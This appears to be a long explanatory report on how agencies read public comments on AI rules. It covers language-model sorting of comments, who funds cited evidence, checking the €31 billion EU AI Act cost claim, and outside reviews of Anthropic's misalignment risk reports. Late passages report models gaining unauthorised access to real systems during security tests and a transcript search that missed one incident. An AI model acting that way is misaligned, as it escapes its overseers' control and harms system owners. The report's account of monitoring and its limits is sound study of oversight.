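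About 60% of GPT-5-mini's claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and almost none argued from experience. Only 5% of its claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's. Most of the models sided with labour unions less often than with any other group. The gap between groups was small for GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, and OpenAI has released better models since. Telling a model to write as a union changed its stance more than its arguments.

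The benchmark tests writing, and sorting is easier because the argument is already in the letter. But a model that tends to predict procedural arguments might wrongly put an unusual letter in a procedural category. Spangher and colleagues warn that a summary with this error would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said", but they haven't tested whether this happens.

The researchers tested their own sorting by having people check 50 labels from each of 11 steps, and the checkers accepted 95% overall. That is encouraging, but 50 labels are few, so a step that scored 95% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Missing text was a bigger problem. Extraction produced usable text from only about 71% of the comments, and from only 43% of those sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does much of the government's work on AI standards.

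### Should agencies read comments this way?

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Transportation Department, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the EPA have declared such uses. Transportation's inventory of AI systems has described using ChatGPT to judge whether a comment supports a rule, summarise it and spot duplicates, and the CDC's has listed a tool that sorts comments by topic. In Britain, *Consult* (2026), the sign-up page for the government's tool of that name, announced a waiting list in July and a rollout across government in 2027.

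Supporters point first to speed. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of handling a medium-sized consultation. CAT also processes every response, whereas human teams sometimes read only a sample of the responses to a large consultation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that a subject as complex as rebuilding Los Angeles after the 2025 fires needs coding that "only AI can practice at scale".

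Supporters also claim that language models are consistent. Human coders don't always agree with each other, and in the benefits test two reviewers chose identical themes for only 65% of responses. But models' answers vary too. Bertaglia and colleagues ran their model at a setting that makes its answers partly random, so a second run would give somewhat different labels. CAT reduces this variation by having several models vote, though voting doesn't help when they all misread a passage in the same way.

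Opponents start from the legal duty to consider comments. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't say that an official must personally read each one, and agencies already pay contractors to sort them. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about stockyard fees, the Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, but that subordinates may sift and analyse it first. An agency could argue that software is another subordinate. That argument is reasonable if the software passes on the right comments and a person reads them. If the software drops a significant comment, the agency has failed to answer it, and blaming the model will hardly help in court.

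Disclosure is easier to settle. The British record for DSIT's *Consult* tool describes it as an initial stage of analysis that civil servants must follow with their own. The US inventories list the tools an agency has but don't show whether it used one to sort a particular docket. Agencies could publish the prompt, the list of themes and the passages that the software skipped, much as Bertaglia and colleagues did. Commenters could then check whether the software had skipped part of their submission, such as a table. But commenters with money at stake may start writing for the software.

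The strongest objection to sorting comments with a language model is that it can miss rare arguments. Suppose a tool catches each mention of an argument 75% of the time. It will almost certainly catch at least one mention of an argument made in 20 letters, but the agency has a one-in-four chance of never seeing an argument made in only one. The odds for common arguments are worse than this suggests, because a tool that misses an argument in one letter will tend to miss it in similar letters.

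The Canadian government used AI to help summarise its consultation on a national AI strategy. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) used embeddings to measure how closely the official summaries matched each of 5,253 responses. The first version of the paper reported that the summaries did worse than the words of randomly chosen participants. A different abstract on the research site The Living Library, apparently from a revision, reports that they did better than random text of the same length, though the statistical significance depended on the embedding model. That comparison is therefore shaky, but in both versions the summaries covered critics of AI and technology worst. The first version also reported poor coverage of short and unusual responses. A Stanford working paper, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*,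 similarly warns that model summaries can underrepresent minority views, and that models are poor judges of such summaries.

Agency staff can read most AI dockets themselves. By IFP's count, about 755 of the comments on the AI Action Plan came from organisations, and more than 90% of those from individuals were extremely short. At 20 minutes for each organisation's letter, five for each longer individual comment and half a minute for each of the rest, one person could read the entire docket in about 400 hours. Five people could do it in two weeks, and a language model could then check for points they had missed.

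## What evidence commenters cite, and who produced it

Commenters support their claims with links, footnotes and reference lists. A reader can check what kind of sources these are and who paid for them. For AI dockets, Tran and colleagues counted the sources but did not judge their quality. Studies of tobacco and food companies examined far fewer sources much more closely, and they provide the best evidence on quality.

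### Counting citations in AI comments

Tran and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash extract the citations from the 2,664 comments they studied, with a separate prompt for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They tested it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. Gemini scored an F1 of 0.86 on the sentences that contained a citation and 0.81 on both links and footnotes. About one in five of the links and footnotes it returned was wrong, and it missed nearly as many. The scores cover all commenters together, so they don't show whether the model did worse on one group's comments.

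The model was prompted to count only explicit citations. If a company mentions a federal standard by name or reports its own test results without a link, neither counts as a citation.

Software and a second model then sorted the citations into four types.

| Type | How the software recognised most of them | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Any link that fits no other type | 14,403 | 54% |
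| Research article | Link to a scholarly site, or a match in an academic index | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resource | Address ending in .gov or .mil | 5,095 | 19% |
| Legal citation | Standard format for statutes, regulations or cases | 1,678 | 6% |

The website category is too broad to indicate much about quality. It includes 3,497 news articles and 276 social media posts, but 9,716 of its citations are classed as "other", which would include both a company's technical report and a blog post.

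Long comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression that compares comments of equal length. It also allows for some organisations and dockets producing more citations than others. The table's last column multiplies each ratio by about four, the number of citations the model estimates for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business | 95% confidence interval | Citations at typical length |
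|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48–0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33–2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government | 2.15 | 1.29–3.59 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83–2.95 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 1.74–3.32 | 9.6 |

The bottom four groups did not differ reliably from one another. Universities cited research at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government sources at 2.3 times, but they cited research no more often than businesses did.

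### Preprints and self-citation

A preprint is a paper posted online before peer review. Preprints made up 41.9% of the research citations whose status Tran and colleagues could establish (1,867 of 4,451). They coded each paper by its status on the day the comment arrived, so a preprint that later appeared in a journal still counts as a preprint. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 had since passed peer review.

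The share of preprints ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the differences between groups disappeared once the model allowed for variation among individual organisations. AI researchers routinely post papers before review, so citing a preprint in an AI docket isn't a warning sign by itself. Tran and colleagues say they don't treat peer review as a measure of quality.

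In this analysis, a self-citation is a link to the commenter's own website or a citation of a paper with an author from the commenter's organisation. More than half of the 779 commenters cited themselves at least once. The 38 who did so most often (5%) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). They were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

Some of this concentration comes from how much organisations file, since one that files long comments in ten dockets will rank high even if it cites itself at an ordinary rate. But self-citation rates still varied widely in a model that adjusted for comment length and total citations. Most organisations fell between about a sixth of the typical rate for their type and nearly six times that rate.

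Businesses cited their own research only 117 times, and 75 of those citations (64.1%) were to preprints. Universities cited their own preprints 178 times. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in their table, self-citations make up 15.6% of cited research for businesses and 40.3% for universities. Only 792 of the 3,817 self-citations across all groups were to research, so most were probably links to commenters' own web pages.

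The measure also misses paid work by outsiders. If a company commissions a study from a consultancy and then cites it, the paper lists no employee as an author and the link leads to someone else's site. Researchers have found many cases of this in the tobacco industry.

### Studies that judged the sources

In 2012 the UK government consulted on standardised packaging, which removes the branding from cigarette packs. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, looked at the sources that four tobacco companies cited for two claims, that the change would hurt the economy and that it would increase smuggling. They found 74 of the 83 sources and asked four questions about each:

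- Did a tobacco company employ, fund or commission the author?
- Is it research, plain facts and figures, a strategy document or opinion?
- Did it appear in a journal, a government publication, the press or a private report?
- Is it about packaging?

They could settle the question of industry ties for all but one of the 74.

| | Tied to the industry (35 sources) | Independent (38 sources) |
|---|---|---|
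| Peer-reviewed article | 0 | 2 |
| Research of any kind | 9 | 10 |
| Opinion | 23 | 9 |
| About packaging | 32 | 9 |

The industry's sources were weaker on most counts but much more likely to be on topic. Excluding every source with an industry tie would remove most of the material about the proposal. The companies probably paid for their own studies or quoted allies because they could find no independent study of packaging that supported them.

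They disclosed the tie for only three of the 35 sources. British American Tobacco (BAT), for example, quoted a warning from the Tobacco Retailers Alliance that small shops would lose customers. It did not mention that the Alliance's money comes from a manufacturers' association, which BAT and two other tobacco companies fund entirely. Tran and colleagues' method would have counted the Alliance as an outside source.

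A citation count includes misleading quotations, and checking whether a company quotes its sources fairly takes much longer than counting them. Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014), in *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, checked quotations in submissions by BAT and Japan Tobacco International (JTI) to the same consultation against the original documents. They found 28 misleading uses in 15 pages of BAT's submission and 13 in 26 pages of JTI's. JTI quoted a government-commissioned review as finding that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed", but left out the rest of the sentence, which said that the findings tended to support a deterrent effect on smoking.

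Ulucanlar and colleagues describe two more techniques. In "mimicked scientific critique", a company demands perfect methods in studies it dislikes but holds its own to a much lower standard. In "evidential landscaping", it brings in loosely related research and omits relevant evidence, such as the companies' internal research on packaging as marketing.

In *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) examined 26 submissions from food and soft-drink associations to World Health Organization consultations and found 114 factual claims about regulation. The associations cited nothing specific for 43 claims and gave references too vague to trace for another 15. The remaining 56 claims relied on 39 sources. Industry had funded 13 of these and had financial links to whoever wrote or published another 13. Only four of the 39 were both independent and peer-reviewed.

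Six claims used those four sources, all in submissions from one soft-drink association, and Lauber and colleagues judged that none represented its source properly. Some of those judgments are more debatable than the total suggests. The association said that a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California, had raised people's calorie intake, and it took its figures from the study's data on what people reported drinking. It left out the study's sales data, which showed that sales of sugary drinks fell and sales of water rose. Many advocates would call that making their best case, though it would have misled an official who relied on it.

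Counting claims shows how much a commenter asserts without support, which counting citations can't show. *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions* reports that in a Scottish consultation on food promotions, the manufacturer Mackie's wrote that the plan would miss about 75% of the foods contributing to obesity and gave no source.

None of these studies compares industry with its opponents, so they can't show that industry's evidence was worse. The three on tobacco packaging and WHO consultations also share a co-author, Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath, and use similar methods, so they don't confirm each other fully independently. Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite themselves more than other commenters do because, by their account, Lauber and colleagues had found this in public health, but Lauber and colleagues studied only industry.

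Two studies of e-cigarette rules compare the evidence that different groups of commenters cite. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examined key comments to the US Food and Drug Administration on flavoured e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation relied more than supporters on sources that had not passed peer review and that had conflicts of interest. *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* examined 21 submissions from industry and 36 from health bodies in New Zealand. Peer-reviewed work made up 37% of industry's sources and 64% of the health bodies' sources. Sources with tobacco industry ties made up 15.5% of industry's sources and 4.3% of the health bodies' sources.

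In New Zealand, 11 of the 18 tobacco-linked sources that industry cited had passed peer review, compared with none of the 35 in the British study. Peer review doesn't show that a source is independent, so a reader has to check both.

### Do few citations mean little capture?

Tran and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the idea that companies use public comments for information capture, which means gaining control of a decision through excessive information. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) gives the fullest account of that idea.

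1. An agency must consider everything it receives, and commenters face no page limits. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs.
2. Companies with technical staff send letters, data and follow-up memos, and each unanswered point could become grounds for a lawsuit.
3. The record grows so long and technical that it is expensive for anyone to follow.
4. Public interest groups live on donations, and donors lose interest as the dispute gets more obscure. The groups drop out.
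5. Agency staff are left with one well-informed side that can sue them.

This can happen without corruption, and Wagner argues that the companies need not even intend it. The evidence comes mainly from EPA rules on toxic air pollutants. Industry sent more than 76% of the comments. Public interest groups, even combined with state and local regulators, sent about 5% and took part in fewer than half of the rules. Before each proposal, the agency recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Wagner concedes that these figures fit the theory but don't show why the groups were missing. Some may never have had the money to take part.

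Tran and colleagues found that AI companies' comments contain fewer citations than other people's comments of equal length, which is evidence against the idea that the companies are overwhelming agencies with scientific literature. The mix of commenters may be even better evidence. Businesses wrote about a quarter of the comments, and although trade associations add to the industry side, many other organisations took part.

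The test compares comments of equal length, though, so it leaves out volume, the main factor in Wagner's account. Tran and colleagues also dropped every attachment after the first, and attachments tend to hold most of the text. BAT and JTI wrote 193 pages in their main submissions on packaging and added 1,071 pages of expert reports. Dropping the reports would remove 85% of what officials had to read, and one experienced researcher needed 26 working days to analyse just 105 of the pages. AI dockets may be less extreme, since only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, but nobody has published how long those attachments were.

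Companies can also leave the citing to their trade associations. Tran and colleagues suggest such a "division of labor," in which firms write informally and the associations supply the statutes and government reports. Combining the two groups would better show what industry as a whole puts before an agency, and would shrink the gap with civil society.

A low citation count also doesn't show whether a firm lacks evidence or is keeping it private. Wagner counts secrecy among the tactics that raise everyone else's costs. When London's transport authority planned to restrict junk-food advertising, KFC had an agency research young people's eating habits and invited officials to a briefing at its lobbyist's office. According to *Corporate political activity in the context of unhealthy food advertising restrictions*, the research was apparently never published, and the Greater London Authority later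 said it had no copy.

Tran and colleagues' main conclusion is fairly careful: comments "alone" give little sign of information capture. They add that companies have other routes, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. They also acknowledge that they did not examine how commenters used each source, don't know what the cited websites contain, and can't tell what effect any of it had on regulators.

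Tran and colleagues borrow two labels from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow a decision to one preferred option, while an "honest broker" tries to widen the range of options. They call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite all four types of source at two to three times the rate businesses do, and they call the low business figures "clear evidence" of issue advocacy. These labels go further than the data, which, as they acknowledge, don't record which options a comment supports. A campaign group can cite journal articles, statutes and news reports in support of a single demand, and often will.

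The label for governments also fits poorly. Tran and colleagues say that government commenters concentrate on government sources, which they cited at about 3.4 times the business rate. But in the same figure, they cited research at 5.6 times the business rate, although both estimates are very uncertain. A test of whether commenters are honest brokers would need to record whether each comment sets out more than one option and whether it cites any evidence against its own position.

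### Which tests would work on AI comments now

The tobacco and food researchers worked with dozens of sources, and Tran and colleagues found 26,540. Some of the older tests would still be practical at that scale. One of the easiest is to check whether a source can be found. In *Strategies used by the Canadian food and beverage industry*, researchers looked for 75 sources that companies and associations had cited to the health ministry and found 54 online. They asked for those the industry had described as available on request and received none.

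| Test | Could someone apply it to AI comments now? |
|---|---|
| Can a reader find the source? | Yes. Software can try every link, and people can chase the rest. |
| Has it passed peer review? | Yes, but it separates AI commenters poorly, because every group cites preprints. |
| Is it research, data, strategy or opinion? | Yes. A model could sort the 9,716 "other" web pages if people checked a sample. |
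| Is it about the measure under discussion? | Yes for a proposed rule. A request for information often has no measure to compare it with. |
| Who paid for it, and did the commenter disclose that? | For a sample only. The British researchers found undisclosed ties slow to uncover. |
| How many factual claims have no source? | Yes. Spangher and colleagues have already used models to split comments into claims. |
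| Does the source support the claim? | For a few important claims. By hand, the work went at about four pages a day. |

The largest gap in the evidence is who paid for the sources cited in AI comments, and a small study could fill it. Two people could each check the same 300 randomly chosen sources, 150 cited by businesses and trade associations and 150 cited by civil society groups and universities. At 20 minutes a source, this would take each person 100 hours. The study would estimate the share of sources with financial ties to within about eight percentage points for each side, which is precise enough to detect a difference of 20 points or more.

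Both sides would need the same test. *An evaluation of the evidence submitted to Australian alcohol advertising policy consultations* (Stafford, Chikritzhs and colleagues, 2021) did this by coding industry and non-industry sources with one framework. In AI dockets, the definition of a financial tie would also have to include philanthropic money. When a nonprofit cites a study that its own main donor funded, the link is as hard to see as the one between BAT and the shopkeepers.

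## Checking a claim made by a commenter with a stake

Commenters can misquote an independent source, and a source they paid for can still be right, so some claims need checking directly. Checking can take a day or more per claim, so it is worthwhile only for claims that would change the decision if they were false.

### Seven steps

1. Isolate the claim. Cut the sentence down to one statement that could be wrong. "The rule will cost billions and drive start-ups abroad" contains two, and evidence for the first does nothing for the second.

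2. Classify it, because each type of claim needs different evidence.

3. Trace it to its first source. A number in a comment may come from a press release, which took it from a report, which took it from somebody else's study. The search ends with whoever collected the data or made the assumption.

4. Compare the source with the commenter's wording. Check the unit, the period and the place, and whether the source gives the number as a finding, an upper limit or an example.

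5. Look for an omitted baseline, meaning what would happen without the rule. If a company already tests its models, those tests are not a cost of a rule that requires testing.

6. Ask for the data. An agency can put questions to a commenter, and an outside reader can write to the organisation. A refusal may have a good reason, but the claim then remains unsupported.

7. Find an independent estimate. If there is none, redo the sum with other plausible assumptions and see which one moves the total most.

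| Type of claim | What to check it against | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The hours, wages and number of firms behind the total | Counts work that firms already do |
| Technical feasibility | Whether anyone already does it, and at what scale | "Impossible" turns out to mean "expensive" |
| Size of a risk | Test results and records of incidents | Presents the worst case as typical |
| Effect on competition | Which firms the rule covers and exempts | A large firm speaks for small ones that the rule exempts |
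| Prediction | How similar forecasts turned out | Gives no date or measure that could prove it wrong |

### The €31 billion estimate

A dispute over the EU's AI Act illustrates the steps. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. The dispute took place in Brussels rather than in a US docket, but the claim and the tables behind it are public.

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the draft law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

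Mueller attributed the underlying figures to the European Commission's impact assessment, but they come from a separate work, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS wrote for the Commission with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, noticed the same confusion.

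The CEPS team imagined an AI system worth €170,000 and listed the tasks needed to meet the law's requirements. They estimated 343 hours of staff time a year, which costs €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security tests and data added €18,300. The total of €29,277 a year is 17% of the system's value.

The study used two market forecasts of AI investment. The higher one adds up to €182.0 billion in the EU from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a reply from the think tank CEPS, concluded that Mueller had probably done this multiplication. The match is close but not exact, since Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, gives €10.9 billion for 2025 alone, while the study's tables give €11.4 billion.

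The 17% is the cost for a company that does not already meet any of the requirements, and the heavy duties apply only to high-risk systems. The CEPS study accounted for both points. The table changes one assumption at a time, using the study's yearly figures.

| Assumptions | EU cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system, higher investment forecast, no allowance for existing practice | €31.3 billion |
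| Subtract what companies already do | €24.2 billion |
| Also count only the 10% of systems assumed to be high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| Also use the lower investment forecast | €1.0 billion |

The total depends mostly on the share of AI systems classed as high-risk, which alone can change it tenfold. Mueller more or less agreed, saying in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the argument came down to how many systems the law would class as high-risk. But even if the law covered every AI system, the cost would be €24 billion, not €31 billion, once the calculation allows for existing practice.

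The claim about investment has the same fault. If companies kept their budgets fixed and paid 17% extra on all AI, they would buy about 15% less of it. If only a tenth of systems carried the extra cost, the reduction would be under 2%.

CEPS was defending its own work, so its figures need checking too. The 10% was an assumption, and CEPS admitted in the study that nobody knew the real share. The allowance for existing practice is also rough. The team ranked sectors by how much data they use, assumed that data-heavy sectors were better prepared, and capped the saving at 50%.

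The €2.4 billion also leaves out quality management systems, the documented procedures that the law requires from providers of high-risk AI. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Commission staff said most companies making AI already had such systems, so including the cost would be misleading. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up. The higher forecast implies about 39,000 high-risk systems in the EU in 2025. If a quarter of them came from different firms that each needed a new quality management system, setup alone would cost at least €1.9 billion, nearly doubling the total.

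Mueller's claim about small firms holds up better. The press release said a small business could face costs of "up to €400,000" for one high-risk product, which is the highest setup cost plus one year's maintenance. CEPS objected that a firm pays this only if it has no quality system. That is true, but some small firms have none.

### What later estimates add

Most later work has put the high-risk share above 10%. Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*, reports a survey of more than 100 European AI start-ups which suggested that at least 33% of systems might be high-risk, compared with the Commission's 5% to 15%. About half of the start-ups expected costs of around €160,000 to €330,000, and 19% expected more. The start-ups would pay these costs, so they have a stake too. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI reviewed 106 business uses of AI. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and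 could not decide about the other 40%.

With the higher forecast and the allowance for existing practice, the Commission's range gives €1.2 billion to €3.6 billion over five years, an 18% share gives €4.4 billion, and a 33% share gives €8.0 billion. So CEPS's preferred total may well be too low, but Mueller's is still about four times the start-ups' figure.

The size of the AI market also matters. The OECD found that the EU had largely met a target of €20 billion a year in AI investment by 2023. The study's lower forecast for that year was €13.1 billion, so its higher forecast looks more realistic, although the OECD measures investment differently.

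Nobody can compare these estimates with measured costs yet. CEPS assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but it became law in 2024, with most high-risk duties due to start in August 2026. In May 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) was explaining new timelines to clients. Apart from early preparation, companies spent almost nothing on those duties from 2021 to 2025, so both sides were wrong about that period for a reason unrelated to their dispute.

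*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) still uses the figure in its headline, but its text puts the cost at €3.3 billion a year. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, and credits the lower number to the association's own work without showing the calculation. The number equals the CEPS study's upper figure for the whole world in 2025, a year for which the study's EU figure was €726 million. The match may be a coincidence, but an official who reads such a claim in a comment should ask whether it is.

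### A compliance guide's estimate

Sellers of compliance services have the opposite stake, and they also gain if customers believe a rule is hard to obey. Standard Intelligence, whose guide to the AI Act looks like marketing for such services, puts the first-year cost of compliance at €350,000 for a small organisation with one high-risk system and €2.88 million for a large one with 25.

The guide covers staff, tools, infrastructure, outside advice and maintenance at 2026 market rates. The closest independent figures are from the CEPS study, which priced each system at €29,277 a year. The table adds one quality system per organisation to that figure and assumes no organisation already meets any of the requirements.

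| Organisation | Guide | Built from the CEPS figures |
|---|---|---|
| One system, first year | €350,000 | €222,000–€359,000 |
| One system, later years | €155,000 | €101,000 |
| 25 systems, first year | €2,880,000 | €925,000–€1,062,000 |
| 25 systems, later years | €1,820,000 | €803,000 |

The first-year figure for a small organisation is believable if the organisation starts from nothing. The figure for a large organisation is about three times what the CEPS numbers support. Higher wages since 2020 could explain part of the gap, and large companies may run more complicated systems. The guide may also count people the company already employs. An agency shouldn't rely on the larger figure until the seller shows the hours and rates.

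A commenter can also make a cost look larger or smaller by choosing what to compare it with. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, compares the cost of duties on general-purpose models with the total investment in building one, which makes almost any compliance cost look small. Mueller compared €400,000 with a small firm's yearly profit and got 40%, although up to €330,000 of that is a one-off payment. Both calculations can be correct, so it helps to write down the amount in euros before looking at any percentage.

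### Forecast costs and measured costs

Economists have compared forecasts with measured costs for older rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. The best-known study is *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), by Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson. They examined 28 rules and treated a forecast as accurate if it came within 25% of the later estimate. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules, too low for three and accurate for 11.

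Harrington and colleagues looked at estimates of cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution avoided or a factory brought into compliance, as well as total cost. For ordinary EPA and OSHA rules, the unit cost estimates were too low about as often as too high. The total cost estimates were too high largely because the rules changed less than planned, since some firms didn't comply or the agency had the baseline wrong. In those cases the agency had probably overestimated the benefits too.

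Unlike other rules, those that use economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, consistently had unit costs below forecast. Before the 1990 acid rain programme, some industry estimates were as high as about $1,500 per ton of sulphur dioxide. Permits sold for less than $150 in the mid-1990s, partly because cheaper rail freight had made low-sulphur coal easier to get.

The findings of later reviews are no more one-sided. In 2005 the White House budget office, OMB, compared forecast and actual ratios of benefits to costs for 47 rules. Agencies had overstated the ratio for 22, understated it for 14 and got it about right for 11. Harrington returned to the question in 2006 with a larger set of rules and found no clear bias in the forecast ratios.

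Forecasts can also be far too low. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required companies to report on their internal financial controls. The SEC estimated an average annual cost of $91,000 per company, excluding the outside auditor's fees. In a 2005 survey by Financial Executives International, which represents finance chiefs, large companies reported an average first-year cost of more than $4 million. The survey covered larger companies than the SEC's average and included auditors' fees, and the group's members disliked the rule, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fortyfold. The case is relevant to AI because many proposed AI rules would also require documentation, internal controls and audits.

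This history doesn't justify cutting every industry estimate by a standard percentage, though some officials and advocates conclude that it does. The reviews mostly cover agencies' own forecasts, so they can't show how much companies exaggerate. They also cover rules that somebody chose to study afterwards, which may not be typical. The errors depend on the kind of rule, too. Halving Mueller's estimate would still have left it more than six times CEPS's upper total, and halving the SEC's would have made a bad forecast worse. If agencies adopted a fixed discount, commenters could raise their estimates to match.

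### Claims that only the company can check

An AI company may tell an agency that its models are safe enough to make a testing rule unnecessary. The company holds most of the evidence for this claim, so an outsider can only ask for the data.

Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The argument is a chain of eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the report in October.

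Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* after seeing only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

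For a regulator, the reviewers' reason matters more than their agreement. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance weakens as models improve, and a rule written this year will apply to next year's models. The withheld examples also show why an agency shouldn't assume that missing evidence is neutral, because someone who read only the public report would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring than someone who read both versions.

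METR then got more access, but the public saw less of what it found. In November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing details that could help other developers. That is a fair commercial reason, but readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions.

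The same day, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The criticism of METR's structure is fair, but METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have liked. For example, its earlier review of the company's February 2026 report found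 that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. To help address this, an agency could ask each company that calls its models safe to name the test result that would change its mind, and to list what it has left out of the public file.

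### What software can check

Language models can now do much of the clerical work in the seven steps. They can find the study behind a press release, compare a quotation with the original and redo a sum. A model with the CEPS tables could reproduce the €31 billion in minutes and find that the figures covered all AI systems.

Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether software can compare a claim with its source. Their tool, SourceCheckup, uses a language model to judge whether a cited web page supports a medical statement, and it agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. The study also found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited, so text written by software needs checking too.

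Checking a claim from scratch is harder. In the AVeriTeC contest, software must find evidence on the web about real claims and reach a verdict on each. In 2025, the best entry found good enough evidence and reached the right verdict for about a third of the claims. That score understates what current tools can do, because the organisers allowed only small open models and about a minute per claim, and much stronger models have appeared since. Neither test used comments to an agency.

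A check can also fail because it doesn't cover all the relevant files. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident. A better model reading the original files wouldn't have found it. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

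Software has the same limit when it checks comments. In 2021 it couldn't have looked up the share of AI systems that the proposed law would class as high-risk, because nobody knew it. A tool that searched the web to check the €31 billion cost estimate would have found news stories repeating the figure and CEPS rejecting it, and counting the pages on each side would not have shown which was right.

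The AI model used to check a claim can also come from a company with a stake in it. Anthropic's risk report, for example, includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the report's misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch errors, but an agency that wants an outside opinion should run the check with another company's model and then have a person read the passages it flags.

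## How much weight to give experts and interested commenters

Readers can't check every claim that matters to a decision. A company may say a rule would cost it $40 million but keep its accounts private, and a professor may say next year's AI models could help someone build a weapon. The reader then has only the claim and some knowledge of who made it.

A commenter's financial interest should lower the weight of an unsupported statement, but not of a calculation that readers can redo, a legal argument, or a dataset that others can test. Interest can still affect which data readers see. A developer that ran five safety tests may file accurate results from only the two that went best.

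### What one statement is worth

A likelihood ratio puts a number on the weight of a statement. It is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

In this example with invented figures, an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that a rule would be very expensive, which means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A firm that would have to pay says the cost is high. It would say so with probability 0.95 if the cost were high and 0.80 if it weren't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.19, so the odds rise to 0.30 and the agency's estimate to 23%.

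| What the agency hears | Chance if the cost is high | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
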